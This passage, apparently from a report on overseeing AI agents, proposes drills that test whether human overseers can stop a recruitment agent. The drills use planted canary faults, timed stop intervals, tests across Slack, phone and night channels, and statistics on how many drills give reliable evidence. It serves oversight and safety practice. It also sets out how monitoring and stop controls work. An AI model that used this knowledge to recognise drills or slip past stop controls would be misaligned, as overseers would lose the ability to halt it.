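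Green proposes that before an institution uses an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. For a stop control, the most direct evidence is a test of whether people can stop the agent.

### Drills that test people as well as software

The parity tests described earlier check whether every channel's software handles a stop the same way, while a drill checks whether a person notices the fault, finds the control and uses it. None of the sources reviewed on stop controls measures how well drills work with agents, so the design below is a recommendation based on the evidence about attention and on emergency practice in other fields.

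To test the overseer, the deployer runs a copy of the recruitment agent that can email only test addresses. Without warning, during a normal shift, the copy starts rejecting every applicant with a gap in their work history. Mitchell and colleagues call such a planted error a canary and suggest that an overseer who misses one take a break, change duties or be retrained. The error should appear among ordinary work, because an overseer who expects a drill will be watching for it.

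An observer records when the fault began, when the overseer first reacted, when they sent the stop, when the harness received it and when the last effect occurred. The intervals between these five times are the four parts of *T*, and they show where to improve. If the overseer took nine minutes to notice the fault and five seconds to press the button, training them to press it faster would save at most five seconds and wouldn't be worth the money.

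The exercise then moves to the other channels. One week the overseer is at a desk with Slack open, and another week they have only a phone. In a third drill, Slack is down and they have to find the alternative themselves. A night drill should involve whoever is on duty that night, including the receptionist, who may not know they are allowed to stop the agent. If stopping requires a manager's agreement, the manager takes part too, and the time spent trying to reach them counts.

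The drill should continue after the overseer presses the control, because an attempted stop can fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of how people's interactions with agents fail, includes cases in which someone recognises a problem and tries to stop the agent but does not regain control. The observer should therefore ask the overseer what has halted, what is still running and which effects need correcting, and compare the answers with the log. If the overseer stops the Slack thread and wrongly believes that the emails have stopped too, the interface has failed the drill rather than the overseer.

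The pass mark for how quickly an overseer stops the agent should depend on how much harm the deployer is willing to accept. If the limit is 20 wrongful rejections and the agent emails one every 20 seconds, the overseer has 400 seconds from the start of the fault to stop it. A team that regularly needs 680 seconds must either become faster or slow the agent down.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a team can reliably stop an agent in time. If a team stops the agent within the time limit in all 20 of its drills, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure. A small company will not manage this for every channel, so it has good reason to also keep a rate limit or an automatic pause.

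Overseers also need to trust the purpose of the exercise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. An overseer who expects punishment for a missed canary may start stopping the agent at every oddity, or learn to recognise drills instead of faults. The deployer should use the results to improve the screen, the workload and the agent's speed before it considers whether the overseer was at fault, and should never penalise anyone for a stop that proves unnecessary.
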